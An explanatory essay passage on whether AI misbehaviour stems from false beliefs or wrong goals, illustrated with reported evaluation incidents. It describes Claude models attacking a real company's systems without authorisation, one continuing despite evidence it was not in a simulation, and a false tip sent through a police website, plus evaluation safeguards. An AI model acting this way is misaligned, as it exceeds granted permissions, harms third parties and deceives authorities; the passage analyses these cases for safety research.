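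The added sentence should state a fact without telling the model what to do. Otherwise the model might stop because it was told to, and the result would show nothing about its earlier belief.

Anthropic used this method on the security incidents and got different results for different models. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so a false belief about permission seems to explain much of what it did. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly said that it was in a simulation. When researchers made it clearer that this was false, it became more willing to acknowledge that it might do real harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its professed belief therefore explains less of its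 behaviour than Anthropic first thought, but a model with no concern about real harm would presumably have carried on despite that evidence.

### Why the remedy depends on the explanation

Better information can correct a false belief. It doesn't correct a wrong goal, and it may help the agent to achieve it. Yudkowsky's example of the sister with pneumonia shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the person looking after her wants her either to live or to die, and either knows what penicillin does or has it backwards:

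| | Thinks penicillin makes her worse | Knows that penicillin helps |
|---|---|---|
| Wants her to live | withholds it; she survives with probability 0.3 | gives it; 0.9 |
| Wants her to die | gives it; 0.9 | withholds it; 0.3 |

Telling a relative the truth about penicillin raises the patient's chance of survival by 0.6 if the relative is loving and lowers it by 0.6 if the relative is murderous. A doctor who sees a relative withholding penicillin needs to know which kind of relative this is before explaining how the drug works.

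The same is true of the police tip. If Claude thought nobody would read it, telling Claude that the form was real would probably have been enough. If Claude wanted to mislead the police, explaining how they sort real tips from spam would have helped it write a more convincing one. If Claude didn't care whether it deceived people, the explanation would have changed nothing, and its developers would have to train it to care. Langosco and colleagues make the related point that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about much worse results than the accidents an incompetent agent causes.

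Some precautions work whatever the explanation is. After finding these cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so a model being evaluated can't send a false tip through a police website. But this protects only the evaluations, and many people use AI agents because the agents can fill in forms on real websites.

Correcting a belief can also be difficult if the agent's goal affects how it interprets evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the security exercise, without the preceding events. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been while working on the task. Mythos 5 already had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet, so a little more was unlikely to help unless its developers also changed how it weighed evidence against finishing the task.
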